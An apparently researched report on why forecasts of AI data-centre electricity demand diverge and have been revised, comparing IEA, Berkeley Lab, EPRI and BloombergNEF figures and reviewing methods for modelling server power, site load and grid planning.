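Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI to an economic model of American energy use running to 2050. They varied the price elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of −0.7, a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 0.7 per cent. Changing the elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2 moved AI's electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. The response to rising incomes mattered far more. With the strongest response they tested, electricity use in mid-century was about 150 per cent above their baseline.

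Those results depend partly on the model's inputs. The researchers took their elasticities from studies of internet access and other digital services, and assumed that energy and computing costs are a small part of what AI services are worth to users. Their baseline also holds energy per computation constant. When they let computing performance double every 2.34 years until 2035, a pace in line with the IEA's estimate for leading chips, AI's electricity use fell to levels they call implausibly low. That suggests that real demand responds to cheaper computing more strongly than their model assumes, or that new uses such as agents appear for reasons other than price and income.

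Unless the shipment forecast changes, a stock model's electricity total does not fall when each chip does more work. This amounts to assuming full rebound, in which new work absorbs the entire saving. Agents could also raise the electricity use of chips already installed. The IEA points out that agents can run continuously without a user waiting, so operators could run them at night, when demand is low. In Berkeley Lab's model, that would push the utilisation of inference servers above the assumed 20 per cent.

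## How far have recent forecasts missed, and why?

Recent forecasts of American data-centre capacity have been too low. At the end of 2025 the country had 11 to 16 per cent more than two leading research firms had predicted, and both have since raised their 2030 forecasts by more than half. But the IEA's forecast of the world's data-centre electricity use has barely changed. Forecasters mostly attribute their misses to the number of chips shipped or sites announced. None of them blames a wrong assumption about efficiency or model size.

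### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Some forecasts give energy in terawatt-hours (TWh) and others give capacity in gigawatts (GW), and converting between them depends on how heavily sites use their grid connections. Berkeley Lab's figure of 649 TWh for 2030 corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections, because Smith and colleagues assume that sites draw, on average, half of what their connections could supply.

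EPRI's gigawatt figures are not directly comparable with Berkeley Lab's because they are close to average demand. In EPRI's scenarios, American data centres need 45 to 94 gigawatts in 2030, or 380 to 790 TWh over the year, which is an average of 43 to 90 gigawatts. EPRI's highest figure, 94 gigawatts, is far below Berkeley Lab's 148 but corresponds to 22 per cent more electricity.

The research firm BloombergNEF expects 118 gigawatts in 2030. At Berkeley Lab's 50 per cent utilisation rate, that would use about 517 TWh a year. If the 118 gigawatts were as close to average demand as EPRI's figures are, annual use would be almost 1,000 TWh.

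Actual electricity use is uncertain too. Bessasparis points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States has no complete inventory of data centres and their electricity use, and that utilities only recently began tracking them as a separate type of customer. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that American data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for the same year, from its analysts at 451 Research. Cryptocurrency mining probably explains part of the difference, because 451 Research includes it in its capacity figures and Berkeley Lab leaves it out. The 132 TWh gap is larger than most errors that forecasters report in their own work.

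### Energy forecasts

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure or outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, world, growth in 2025 | Roughly 17% | 17%, to 485 TWh | Negligible |
| IEA, world, 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025) | 950 TWh (April 2026) | +0.5% |
| Smith and colleagues, US, 2024 | Range in the 2024 report | 192 TWh | At the low end of the range |
| Smith and colleagues, US, 2028 | 6.7–12.0% of US electricity | 464 TWh | In the middle of the range |
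| EPRI, US, 2030 | At most 403 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh (2026) | Range 60% higher, by EPRI's count |

The IEA has the steadiest forecasting record. It originally forecast that data centres would use about 945 TWh by 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and has since changed that figure by only 5 TWh. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that use grew 17 per cent that year, in line with the agency's projection.

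That 17 per cent is an estimate, however, and the IEA calculates consumption from server shipments, as it does in its forecast. Company accounts would be a more independent check, but the largest operators had not published theirs for 2025 when the IEA wrote its report. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh, about a quarter of the world's data-centre total and 20 per cent more than the year before. That figure is also partly an estimate, because the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water use.

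Nobody can check the 2030 figure against an outcome yet, but the IEA has reviewed it. The agency considered raising the figure because investment was booming and lists of planned projects were growing. It left the figure unchanged because it judged that shortages of equipment and money, along with local opposition, would roughly offset this growth.

Berkeley Lab's forecast also combines offsetting changes. Smith and colleagues attribute their low estimate for 2024 mainly to a downward revision in the reported number of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, along with new assumptions about the power and utilisation of inference servers. The same changes lowered the figure for 2023 from 176 TWh in the 2024 report to about 168 TWh. Yet the new forecast for 2028 is in the middle of the old range, because newer servers draw more power, the model now counts custom chips such as Google's TPUs, and the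 forecast of total server shipments in 2028 is 20 per cent higher than before.

EPRI's forecast moved the most. EPRI's 2024 study had four scenarios, in which electricity use grew by 3.7 to 15 per cent a year. The fastest reached 403 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Central, an industry website. In the 2026 study, the *lowest* scenario reaches about 380. On Berkeley Lab's figures, American use grew by roughly 18 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, so the country has already outpaced EPRI's fastest scenario from 2024. (Part of the 2025 figure is a projection, because the shipment data covered only the first three quarters.)

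### Capacity forecasts

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US data centre capacity will reach 118 gigawatts in 2030 and 194 in 2035. Seven months earlier, the firm had forecast 106 gigawatts for 2035, which was 36 per cent above its April 2025 forecast (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Its forecast for 2035 has therefore grown about 2.5-fold in 15 months. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports similar revisions at 451 Research.

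| Forecast | Earlier figure (GW) | Later figure or outcome (GW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, US, end of 2025 | About 40 | 47 | +16% |
| BloombergNEF, Texas grid, end of 2025 | 7.4 | 8.9 | +20% |
| 451 Research, US, end of 2025 | 58 | 64.4 | +11% |
| BloombergNEF, US, 2030 | About 78 | 118 | +52% |
| 451 Research, US, 2030 | 117.1 | 183.2 | +56% |
| BloombergNEF, US, 2035 | 106 | 194 | +83% |

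451 Research published its forecast for the end of 2025 in June 2025, only six months ahead. The 11 per cent error understates how far the forecast missed, because most of the capacity already existed. The actual total of 64.4 gigawatts was 25 per cent higher than a year earlier, which puts the 2024 total at about 51.5. The June forecast therefore implied growth of 6.5 gigawatts over the year, but the country added almost 13.

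The higher starting point explains only a small part of the revision for 2030. In June 2025, 451 Research expected capacity to double in five years. Doubling from 64.4 gigawatts instead of 58 would have raised the 2030 forecast from 117 gigawatts to about 130. The other 53 gigawatts of the increase come from assuming faster growth, with capacity now forecast to nearly triple.

BloombergNEF attributes its latest revision mainly to its list of announced American projects, which grew by 101 gigawatts between December 2025 and July 2026. The projects are also getting bigger. The firm told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that a one-gigawatt site had counted as large a year earlier, and that its list now has more than 70 of at least that size. The previous revision had a similar cause. Utility Dive reported at the time that over a quarter of the 150 major projects announced in the year before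 December 2025 were larger than 500 megawatts.

Much of the newly announced capacity seems unlikely to open by 2030. BloombergNEF finds that the biggest cloud companies take 5.3 years to plan and build a site, and that other developers, who account for most of the new projects, take 8.4. At those speeds, a site that entered planning at the start of 2026 would open in 2031 if a big cloud company built it and in 2034 if another developer did. The firm says that development is getting faster, and some developers may do much of the planning before they announce a project. But companies that have never built a data centre are behind 52 of the 100 largest projects, and those 52 total 87 gigawatts. The typical project among the 100 is 8.7 times the size of the largest one its developer has finished.

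A capacity forecast can also be too low even when the energy forecast is right. EPRI warns that new sites take several years to reach full use and that their peak demand usually stays well below the announced capacity. Some of the extra 7 gigawatts that BloombergNEF found at the end of 2025 may have been in buildings with few servers.

### The IEA and Berkeley Lab disagree about 2030

In early 2025, the IEA forecast that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is 649 TWh, about 50% more, although both forecasts start from server shipments. Smith and colleagues say the gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the assumed number of shipments.

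The IEA and Berkeley Lab forecasts start from similar estimates of US data centre electricity use in 2024. *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, by Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues, cites IEA research giving the United States 43 to 44 per cent of the world's data centres. That comes to about 180 TWh, compared with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. To reach their 2030 totals, the IEA's figure has to grow by about 15 or 16 per cent a year and Berkeley Lab's by 22 or 23 per cent.

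Berkeley Lab used data from late 2025, which may explain part of the gap. But the IEA has since updated its model with newer shipment data and still expects about 950 TWh worldwide in 2030. If the United States used 649 TWh of that, the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh, up from roughly 250 TWh in 2025. That is growth of less than 4 per cent a year, which is hard to believe when the IEA says planned projects in the European Union would add 2.3 times the EU's current capacity. At least one of the two forecasts is probably far off.

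One possible fault is in Berkeley Lab's data on custom chips. IDC estimates only worldwide shipments, and Smith and colleagues assume that all of these chips go to the United States, although Google, for example, rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. In Berkeley Lab's scenarios, adding 15 per cent to shipments of custom chips raises consumption in 2030 by 15 TWh, which suggests that all custom chips together account for roughly 100 TWh. Even if all of them were abroad, that would close less than half of the gap with the IEA.

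Cutting shipments of all accelerators by 15 per cent lowers Berkeley Lab's total by 71 TWh. At that rate, shipments would have to be about 46 per cent lower for the total to match the IEA's. Even Berkeley Lab's lowest scenario, at 521 TWh, is 21 per cent above the IEA's figure.

### Forecasts that were too high

Electric utilities, by contrast, have often overestimated demand. Manickaraj and colleagues compared the peak demand forecasts that Georgia Power filed with the federal energy regulator with the demand that followed. The forecasts from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high. Those from 2017 onwards were closer until the 2023 forecast, which again rises much more steeply than demand had. These forecasts cover all of the utility's customers, so the old errors are weak evidence about data centres in particular. They do fit the incentive that the researchers describe, in which regulators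 guarantee that utilities in the region recover the cost of new power plants, so customers often pay if a utility builds too many.

Manickaraj and colleagues also tested the current forecasts of utilities in four southeastern states, which expect data-centre demand to grow from 4.3 gigawatts in 2025 to 13 in 2030 and 15.4 in 2035. They ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing growth rates at random from 15 published scenarios. The utilities' forecast was higher than the vast majority of results.

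This evidence is weaker than it seems. The utilities' figures imply growth of about 25 per cent a year to 2030, and only one of the 15 scenarios was faster, so the simulations were almost certain to come out lower. Most of those scenarios date from 2025 or before, and several forecasters have raised their figures since. The study also assumes that the Southeast grows at the same pace as the country or the world. 451 Research expects demand in Georgia to rise by 35 per cent in 2026, the same growth that the utilities forecast for the region that year.

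The study is unusual in modelling efficiency explicitly. In one set of simulations, better cooling, chips and software may arrive at random dates, each lowering the capacity data centres need. The researchers treat the resulting capacity estimates as a lower bound, partly because the simulations leave out the rebound effect and some of the growth rates they drew from already allow for better technology.

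A much older overestimate came from assuming too much power per device. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that half of America's electricity could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, including Jonathan Koomey, replied that they had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Data centres still used only 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024, and the home and office computers that Huber and Mills also counted add far too little to bring the total to half.

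Forecasts would overestimate demand the most if they counted every request to connect to the grid. In December 2024, Texas's grid operator had requests for about 63 gigawatts from large customers, roughly three-quarters of it for data centres. Requests reached 130 gigawatts by April 2025 and over 230 by January 2026, while the record demand on the Texas grid is 85 gigawatts. If data centres' share of the queue has stayed the same, they have asked for about 170 gigawatts in Texas alone, whereas BloombergNEF expects 118 in the whole country in 2030. The IEA concludes that project lists alone are not a reliable guide to future demand.

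Utilities learn how much of their data-centre queue is real when they ask developers for money or a signature. AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than half after it tightened its rules. Exelon, which owns utilities in several eastern and midwestern states, had already removed the least likely projects from its published figure, but its "high probability" data-centre load still fell by 40 per cent to 11 gigawatts in July 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*). The company's finance chief said that requiring developers to sign transmission agreements had weeded out speculative projects.

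Politics can also stop projects. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity face new risk after the November midterm elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is nearly as much data center capacity as BloombergNEF expects the whole country to have in 2035. Much of the planned capacity would probably never have opened anyway.

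### What forecasters blame

| Change | Reason the forecasters give | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF raises 2030 and 2035 | 101 GW of newly announced projects, and larger sites | Announced projects |
| EPRI raises 2030 | A surge in projects announced or under construction | Announced projects |
| Smith and colleagues lower 2024 | Fewer GPUs shipped; inference servers less busy than assumed | Shipments and utilisation |
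| Smith and colleagues and the IEA differ on 2030 | Different shipment forecasts | Shipments |
| IEA keeps 2030 almost unchanged | Shortages offset booming investment | Shipments and announced projects |
| Exelon cuts its expected load | Speculative projects dropped out | Announced projects |

451 Research's revision is missing from the table because S&P Global attributes it only to the general growth of AI.

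EPRI publishes its rules for estimating how many projects will open. Its low scenario includes most projects under construction and 25 per cent of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all projects under construction, 75 per cent of those in advanced planning and 10 per cent of those in early planning. The high scenario includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning and 30 per cent of those in early planning. Because these percentages are fixed, the forecast rises whenever developers announce more projects, whether or not expected demand for computing has risen.

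Only Berkeley Lab's explanation includes utilisation. Utilisation can't account for the misses by BloombergNEF and 451 Research, because a site's capacity doesn't depend on how busy its servers are.

Forecasters discuss efficiency as a source of uncertainty about the future. EPRI lists the pace of improvement in algorithms, hardware and software among the reasons AI is hard to forecast. The IEA expects efficiency gains to reduce electricity use and heavier uses such as agents to increase it. Neither says that a wrong efficiency figure caused a revision. The direction of the recent misses is also evidence against this explanation. Underestimating efficiency gains should make a forecast too high, unless extra use absorbs the gains, but the forecasts for the end of 2025 were too low.

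No one explaining these misses mentions model size. Larger models may still be behind some of the extra chip orders and new sites, but the forecasting record does not support Chen and colleagues' claim that conventional forecasts fail because energy use rises faster than model size.

### How shortages steady the near term

Over the next few years, AI's electricity use will depend more on what suppliers can deliver than on what AI companies want. Memory supply is the tightest limit. The price of memory rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine. In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years. A forecaster who knows these limits can predict electricity use in 2028 fairly well even if the demand forecast is wrong.

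The IEA's scenarios reflect this. Its Lift-Off scenario assumes that people adopt AI faster than in its central case. In its 2025 projections, the two scenarios differed widely by 2030. The IEA now projects a smaller gap in the near term, because companies would not be able to get the equipment for much faster growth. After 2030 the gap widens as new factories open and demand matters more.

Shortages also make a forecast less sensitive to efficiency. Tom Wilson, an EPRI researcher, said in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much more efficient server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to affect power demand much by 2028. For the same reason, the forecasts' record since 2024 is a poor test of the fixed-efficiency assumption.

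Forecasts based on chip sales can differ from those that account for limits on power. BloombergNEF made a second forecast based on expected chip sales, in which the world adds 325 gigawatts of data centres between 2023 and 2033, 207 of them in the United States. Its main forecast, which allows for energy constraints, is 63 gigawatts lower for the United States by 2033. The firm suggests that companies might close the gap by replacing old chips sooner, sending more chips abroad, buying fewer, or building sites and power plants faster than anyone has before.

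Smith and colleagues say Berkeley Lab's model does not account for changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of power, so the model assumes that every chip in the shipment forecast goes into a working data centre. Their central forecast would require an average of 17.4 gigawatts of new grid connections a year. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data-centre demand in a year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if the grid cannot connect data centres faster, Berkeley Lab's forecast of 649 TWh depends on developers generating a good deal of their own power.

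Many developers plan to build their own gas plants, which makes the grid a less strict limit than memory. In BloombergNEF's main forecast, data centres need 48 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by 2035 if the grid keeps connecting 10 gigawatts a year. Developers have announced 124 gigawatts, but only 56 per cent of that has a target date. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States, and its satellite images show that about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. These plants also need gas turbines, which have a five-year wait, and a site that relies on them must build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses.

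Funding could limit data-centre growth before equipment supply does. The IEA's central forecast implies that companies will invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than they can fund from their own income. The agency therefore expects growth to depend on how much investors think AI will earn. By early 2026, the share prices of the large cloud companies had stopped rising, and those of smaller firms that rent out AI chips had lost almost all their gains since March 2025.

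## What would a forecast need in order to follow AI workloads?

To follow AI workloads, a forecaster would have to know how many requests people and agents will make, how long the answers will be, which models will generate them and how operators will spread the requests across servers. Given that information, researchers can now predict a server's power draw to within a few per cent. But AI companies publish little of it, and even they can't know it years ahead.

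### From requests to a site's load

The most complete method starts with individual requests and ends with the power a whole site draws over a day. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, build it on traces, which are recordings of GPU power taken four times a second while a server answers requests. The method has five steps:

1. Record a server running a given model at several request rates, and sort the readings into 8 to 12 typical power levels, from idle to full load.
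2. Train a small neural network to predict the power level from the number of requests in progress and the latest change in that number. A rise usually means that the chips are reading a new prompt, which takes more power than writing.
3. Take a real or invented schedule of requests, with prompt and answer lengths, and simulate when each one starts and finishes.
4. Use the network to turn the schedule into a power trace for each server.
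5. Add up the servers, allow 1 kilowatt each for everything except the GPUs, and multiply by the PUE.

The planner has to supply the number of servers, the type of GPU, the model, the pattern of requests and the PUE.

Wilkins and colleagues recorded seven models on A100 and H100 servers and tested the method on recordings not used in training. The median error in GPU energy ranged from 0.6 to 4.5 per cent for the five dense models. It was about 11 per cent for the two mixture-of-experts models, because the choice of experts changes the power in ways that cannot be inferred from the number of requests. In a separate comparison for one dense model, the method's error was 6 per cent, while assuming constant average power gave an error of 17 per cent. Assuming that the GPUs always drew their rated power overstated energy by 244 per cent.

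They then simulated a site of 240 A100 servers handling a day of programming requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The site's rated power was 1.19 megawatts, but its actual draw in the simulation peaked at 0.75 megawatts and averaged 0.63. A planner who used the rating would request a grid connection about 60 per cent too large and overstate the day's electricity use by almost 90 per cent.

Nobody has checked that simulated site against meter readings from a real one. Wilkins and colleagues shifted the Azure traffic by a random amount for each server, so the servers' bursts rarely coincided. If real bursts arrived together, the peak would be higher. The allowance of 1 kilowatt per server also looks low for newer machines. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured drew up to 2.8 kilowatts more than the combined rating of its chips. Because the method keeps PUE constant, it also misses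 the extra cooling needed on hot days.

### A formula for one server

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, offer a formula that needs no neural network. It predicts the combined power of a server's GPUs:

**GPU power = number of GPUs × (idle power + power scale × saturation)**

Idle power here is measured with a model loaded. The power scale is roughly the extra power the GPU draws at full load. Saturation is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with model size per GPU, the number of requests in progress and the length of the text, following an S-shaped curve that flattens near the GPU's limit. Further factors adjust for the GPU's clock speed and for storing numbers in shorter formats.

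The researchers call this a scaling law for power, though it is not a power law in the mathematical sense, where one quantity grows as a fixed power of another. They tried a power law first, but its error on runs left out of the fitting was about twice as large as that of the form they chose, because a power law has no ceiling.

They fitted the formula to 253 runs on A100, H100 and H200 chips, with a median error of 2.7 per cent in average GPU power. On groups of runs they left out of the fitting, the median error ranged from 1.3 to 6.1 per cent. The formula is least accurate when a model is split across several chips. For Llama 3.1 70B under steady load, it overpredicted power by about 10 per cent. It also predicts a maximum of 725 watts for the H200, above the chip's 700-watt limit. The measurements leave out the rest of the server and cover only one brand of chip and one serving program.

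### Why server power does not give demand

With the published constants, an H200 serving 32 requests at once draws about 612 watts for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 670 watts, only 9 per cent more, for a model with 32 billion. The larger model mostly slows the chip down, because the chip is already near its power limit.

Suppose energy per token grows as size to the power 0.91, as it did in the single-chip tests of Qwen2.5 models. A model four times larger would then need about 3.5 times the energy per token. If the chip draws only 9 per cent more power, it generates less than a third as many tokens per second, and the operator needs about 3.2 times as many chips to serve the same users. The formula can predict each chip's power correctly and still miss the need for more chips. The SIMPLE law, which predicts energy per token, would capture the rise in energy per answer but not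 how many answers people want.

Both the formula and the trace method also assume the requests are already known. Wang, Singh and colleagues read the number of requests in progress from the server's log, but a forecaster looking at 2030 has no such log. Garland and Heneghan's estimates for one university in 2030 spanned a 20-fold range, so a 3 per cent error in server power is trivial by comparison.

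### Why planners need the shape of the load

Planners can use annual energy to estimate how much fuel a system will burn, but they need peak demand to size power lines and plants. A forecast also needs to show how fast demand changes, because grid operators have to keep reserve plants or batteries ready to follow rapid rises and falls in power, called ramps.

According to the IEA, the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half their rated capacity within a second. If servers rated at 100 megawatts all swung together, their load would change by more than 50 megawatts in a second. Alberta's grid operator limits changes in load from data centres on its transmission network to 10 megawatts a minute. Batteries can absorb the difference, and the IEA estimates that data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. Sudden losses of load are also a danger. In July 2024,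 a single fault on the transmission network in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to disconnect almost at once.

Training causes large swings in power demand because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) models this cycle together with the timing of jobs at a site. According to the paper, models that smooth over this variation understate both the peaks and the reserve planners need.

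Inference is less synchronised, but mixing it with other work does not remove the ramps. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated data centres where inference and other work share GPUs. Queued jobs filled the gaps between users' requests, which made total power steadier. Short ramps stayed large because power still changed quickly with users' requests.

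A software setting can change power ramps while leaving annual energy use almost the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, tested chunked prefill, which splits the reading of a long prompt into small pieces and runs them between other users' work. On a consumer GPU under heavy load, the smallest pieces cut the average ramp by about 35 per cent, changed peak power by less than 2 per cent and raised energy per token by 2 per cent.

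The researchers then combined the recordings into a simulated fleet of 10,000 servers. Chunking cut the fleet's need for fast-ramping reserve by about 24 per cent under heavy load and 12 per cent under moderate load. If 5 per cent of the servers moved together, the fleet needed eight times the reserve, and if all of them did, it needed about 158 times as much. The saving from chunking was too uncertain to detect for changes measured over five seconds or more, so chunking may not help a site meet a per-minute limit. They had no data from a site's meter.

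Operators can also use one workload to offset another. *Inference as Flexibility* (2026) simulates a 150-megawatt site that briefly cuts the power used for inference while a training job starts up, so its battery has to cover less of the ramp. Users get slower service during the cut. To forecast the site's ramps, a planner therefore needs to know how the operator will run it as well as what equipment it contains.

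### Ninety seconds ahead and five years ahead

Forecasts of the next minute or so are already accurate, but they solve a different problem. In *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on eight months of power readings from a cluster of 448 GPUs. The networks used the previous 300 seconds of readings to predict power over the next 90 seconds, with average errors of 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Their predictions lagged behind sudden spikes, which grid operators most need to anticipate. The data date from 2021, when the cluster ran mostly image-recognition models on chips that are now several generations old.

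Such a forecast works because power in the next minute usually resembles power in the last one, so it can fail quickly when the pattern changes. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts that give a range, using readings from a cluster of the same size. The range was supposed to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, but after the cluster's utilisation changed, it did so only 63.4 per cent of the time. Continually correcting the range with fresh readings raised the figure to 87.3 per cent.

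That repair is possible because the true value arrives seconds after each forecast. A forecast made in 2026 for 2030 can't be checked against the true value until 2030, though figures for the years between can show whether it is drifting. Long-range errors also have different causes. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) lists new models and chips, competition between AI companies, supply shortages and policy as the main drivers of long-range demand, and points out that traditional load models omit them. A grid planner needs to know which projects will be built, when they will open, how fast they will fill and whether they can cut their use when power is short.

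Some planners have begun to answer these questions project by project. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how the California Energy Commission takes the capacity that data centres have requested from utilities and adjusts it for how likely each project is to go ahead, how heavily it will use its connection and how quickly it will fill. A hypothetical 200-megawatt request with a 60 per cent chance of going ahead and an average load of half its connection would add 60 megawatts to the forecast, spread over the years in which the site fills. Georgia Power instead simulates many random outcomes to estimate how much of the requested load will appear.

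Both methods need good estimates of the factors, and both are too new to have much of a track record. Like other project counts, neither includes model size or tokens.

### Ranges and revisions

Nobody can determine these factors precisely, so several organisations recommend planning for a range of scenarios. Bessasparis, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that experts look for "least regrets" investments instead of a single "most likely" scenario, such as a new power line that a region would need whether it had 5, 10 or 20 gigawatts of data centres. Planners can delay a gas plant that would be needed only in the highest scenario.

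*Large loads and data centers*, by the energy consultancy E3, recommends building the forecast range from an inventory of sites, varying each site's timing, cancellation risk and operation. E3 finds that utilities use such different methods that regulators struggle to explain why expected load can change by several gigawatts from one filing to the next. In a longer paper, E3 (2025) also calls for verified starting figures and regular checks of forecasts against results. The starting figures matter because estimates of American use in 2025 already differ widely.

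A wide range is useful only if it contains the outcome about as often as it should. Yao and colleagues' test could be applied to annual forecasts too, by counting how often the actual figure fell inside the published range. EPRI's 2024 range for 2030 was evidently too narrow, since its 2026 range barely overlaps with it. Frequent revision helps, and the IEA has promised to update its projections regularly. But a planner who has already ordered a gas plant can't easily revise that decision, so updates are most useful before large commitments.

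### What companies disclose

Better disclosure would narrow the range of estimates for existing demand. Most large operators publish their company-wide electricity use once a year, though the IEA had to estimate Amazon's. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have given energy figures for a typical prompt. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI have reported chip-hours or energy for training some of their open models.

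Companies rarely publish the numbers that the trace method and the power formula need, such as the number of requests each model handles, the lengths of prompts and answers, the batch sizes and how busy the servers are. Wilkins and colleagues observe that operators have strong incentives to keep these details private. A rival could use traffic figures and batch sizes to estimate the cost and profit of each answer.

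The IEA asks technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically and work more closely with grid operators. Annual energy figures alone would give a forecast a better starting point, but would not show whether growth came from more users, longer answers or larger models. Quarterly totals of tokens read and written, grouped into a few model sizes, would be more useful. A company could publish these totals without revealing its model designs, although rivals would still learn about its market share.

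### Getting information without full disclosure

Alternatively, the operator could keep its traffic data and give the utility only a simulated load profile, produced with software that Wilkins and colleagues have released. They do not claim that this guarantees privacy, since a detailed profile might still reveal something about the traffic. The utility would also have to trust the operator's inputs until the site opened and its meter could confirm them.

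*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes a similar exchange for daily operations, in three stages:

1. The grid operator works out which combinations of power draw at the different sites would keep the network safe. It gives the data-centre operator a slightly cautious version of these limits, without the network data behind them.
2. The data-centre operator divides its training and inference between sites within those limits. It sends back a power schedule, with alerts for checkpoints, the moments when training pauses to save its progress and power drops. The jobs themselves stay private.
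3. The grid operator schedules power plants around that plan, allowing for errors in the timing of checkpoints and in the output of wind and solar farms.

The researchers tested the scheme on two simulated networks, one based on New York's. The scheme gives a grid operator a reliable schedule for the near future, but the data-centre operator can't schedule work for users it doesn't yet have.

For longer horizons, financial terms can give developers a reason to reveal how much power they expect to use. Bessasparis recommends upfront deposits and "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer pays for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to draw 60 megawatts but requests 100 to be safe. If the utility sets a minimum charge of 80 per cent of the request, the developer will pay for 80 megawatts and use only 60. Requesting 75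 would lower the minimum to 60, so the developer cuts its request, and the utility learns roughly what the developer expects without seeing its business plan.

The IEA suggests faster connections for data centres that agree to reduce their load when the grid is short of power. A developer that accepts the offer shows that some of its work can wait, which a utility could not easily find out by asking.

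These terms have already removed many speculative projects, shrinking the queues at AEP Ohio and Exelon. They work less well on a wealthy developer that is unsure how much power it will need. At a hypothetical charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, the 20 wasted megawatts would cost $2.4 million a year, which a company spending billions on chips might willingly pay for room to grow. A contract also reveals only the megawatts the developer expects to need, so if the developer has misjudged how much computing its next model will take, the utility's forecast will be wrong too.

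### If a provider switches its main model

Suppose an AI provider replaces its main model with one four times larger, and the number of requests stays the same. The table shows how this would affect each kind of forecast.

| Method | What would register the switch | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 90 seconds ahead | A change in the site's power readings | Within minutes |
| Server power formula | Someone entering the new model's size and the requests in progress | At once, even before the switch |
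| Load-trace model | Someone recording the new model on a server | After about six hours of recording for each set-up |
| Tasks × tokens × energy per token | A new figure for energy per token | When the provider publishes one or a researcher estimates it |
| Stock model | Extra chip orders | Months later, when analysts count or predict them |
| Project count | A request for a new or larger site | When the developer applies or announces it |
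| Scenario range | A revision, unless a scenario already allows for it | At the next update |
| Company accounts | Higher electricity use for the whole company | Up to a year or more later |

The first row is less helpful than it looks. If the provider's chips were already busy, the formula implies that their power would rise by only about 9 per cent, so the meter would show little change. The main effect would be a queue of users, which would change a stock model's forecast only if the provider bought more chips.

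A switch to a more efficient model could be just as hard to detect, because the provider might use the freed capacity for agents or training and leave the site's power use about the same. To forecast the effect, a planner would need to know what the provider intended to do with the spare chips.
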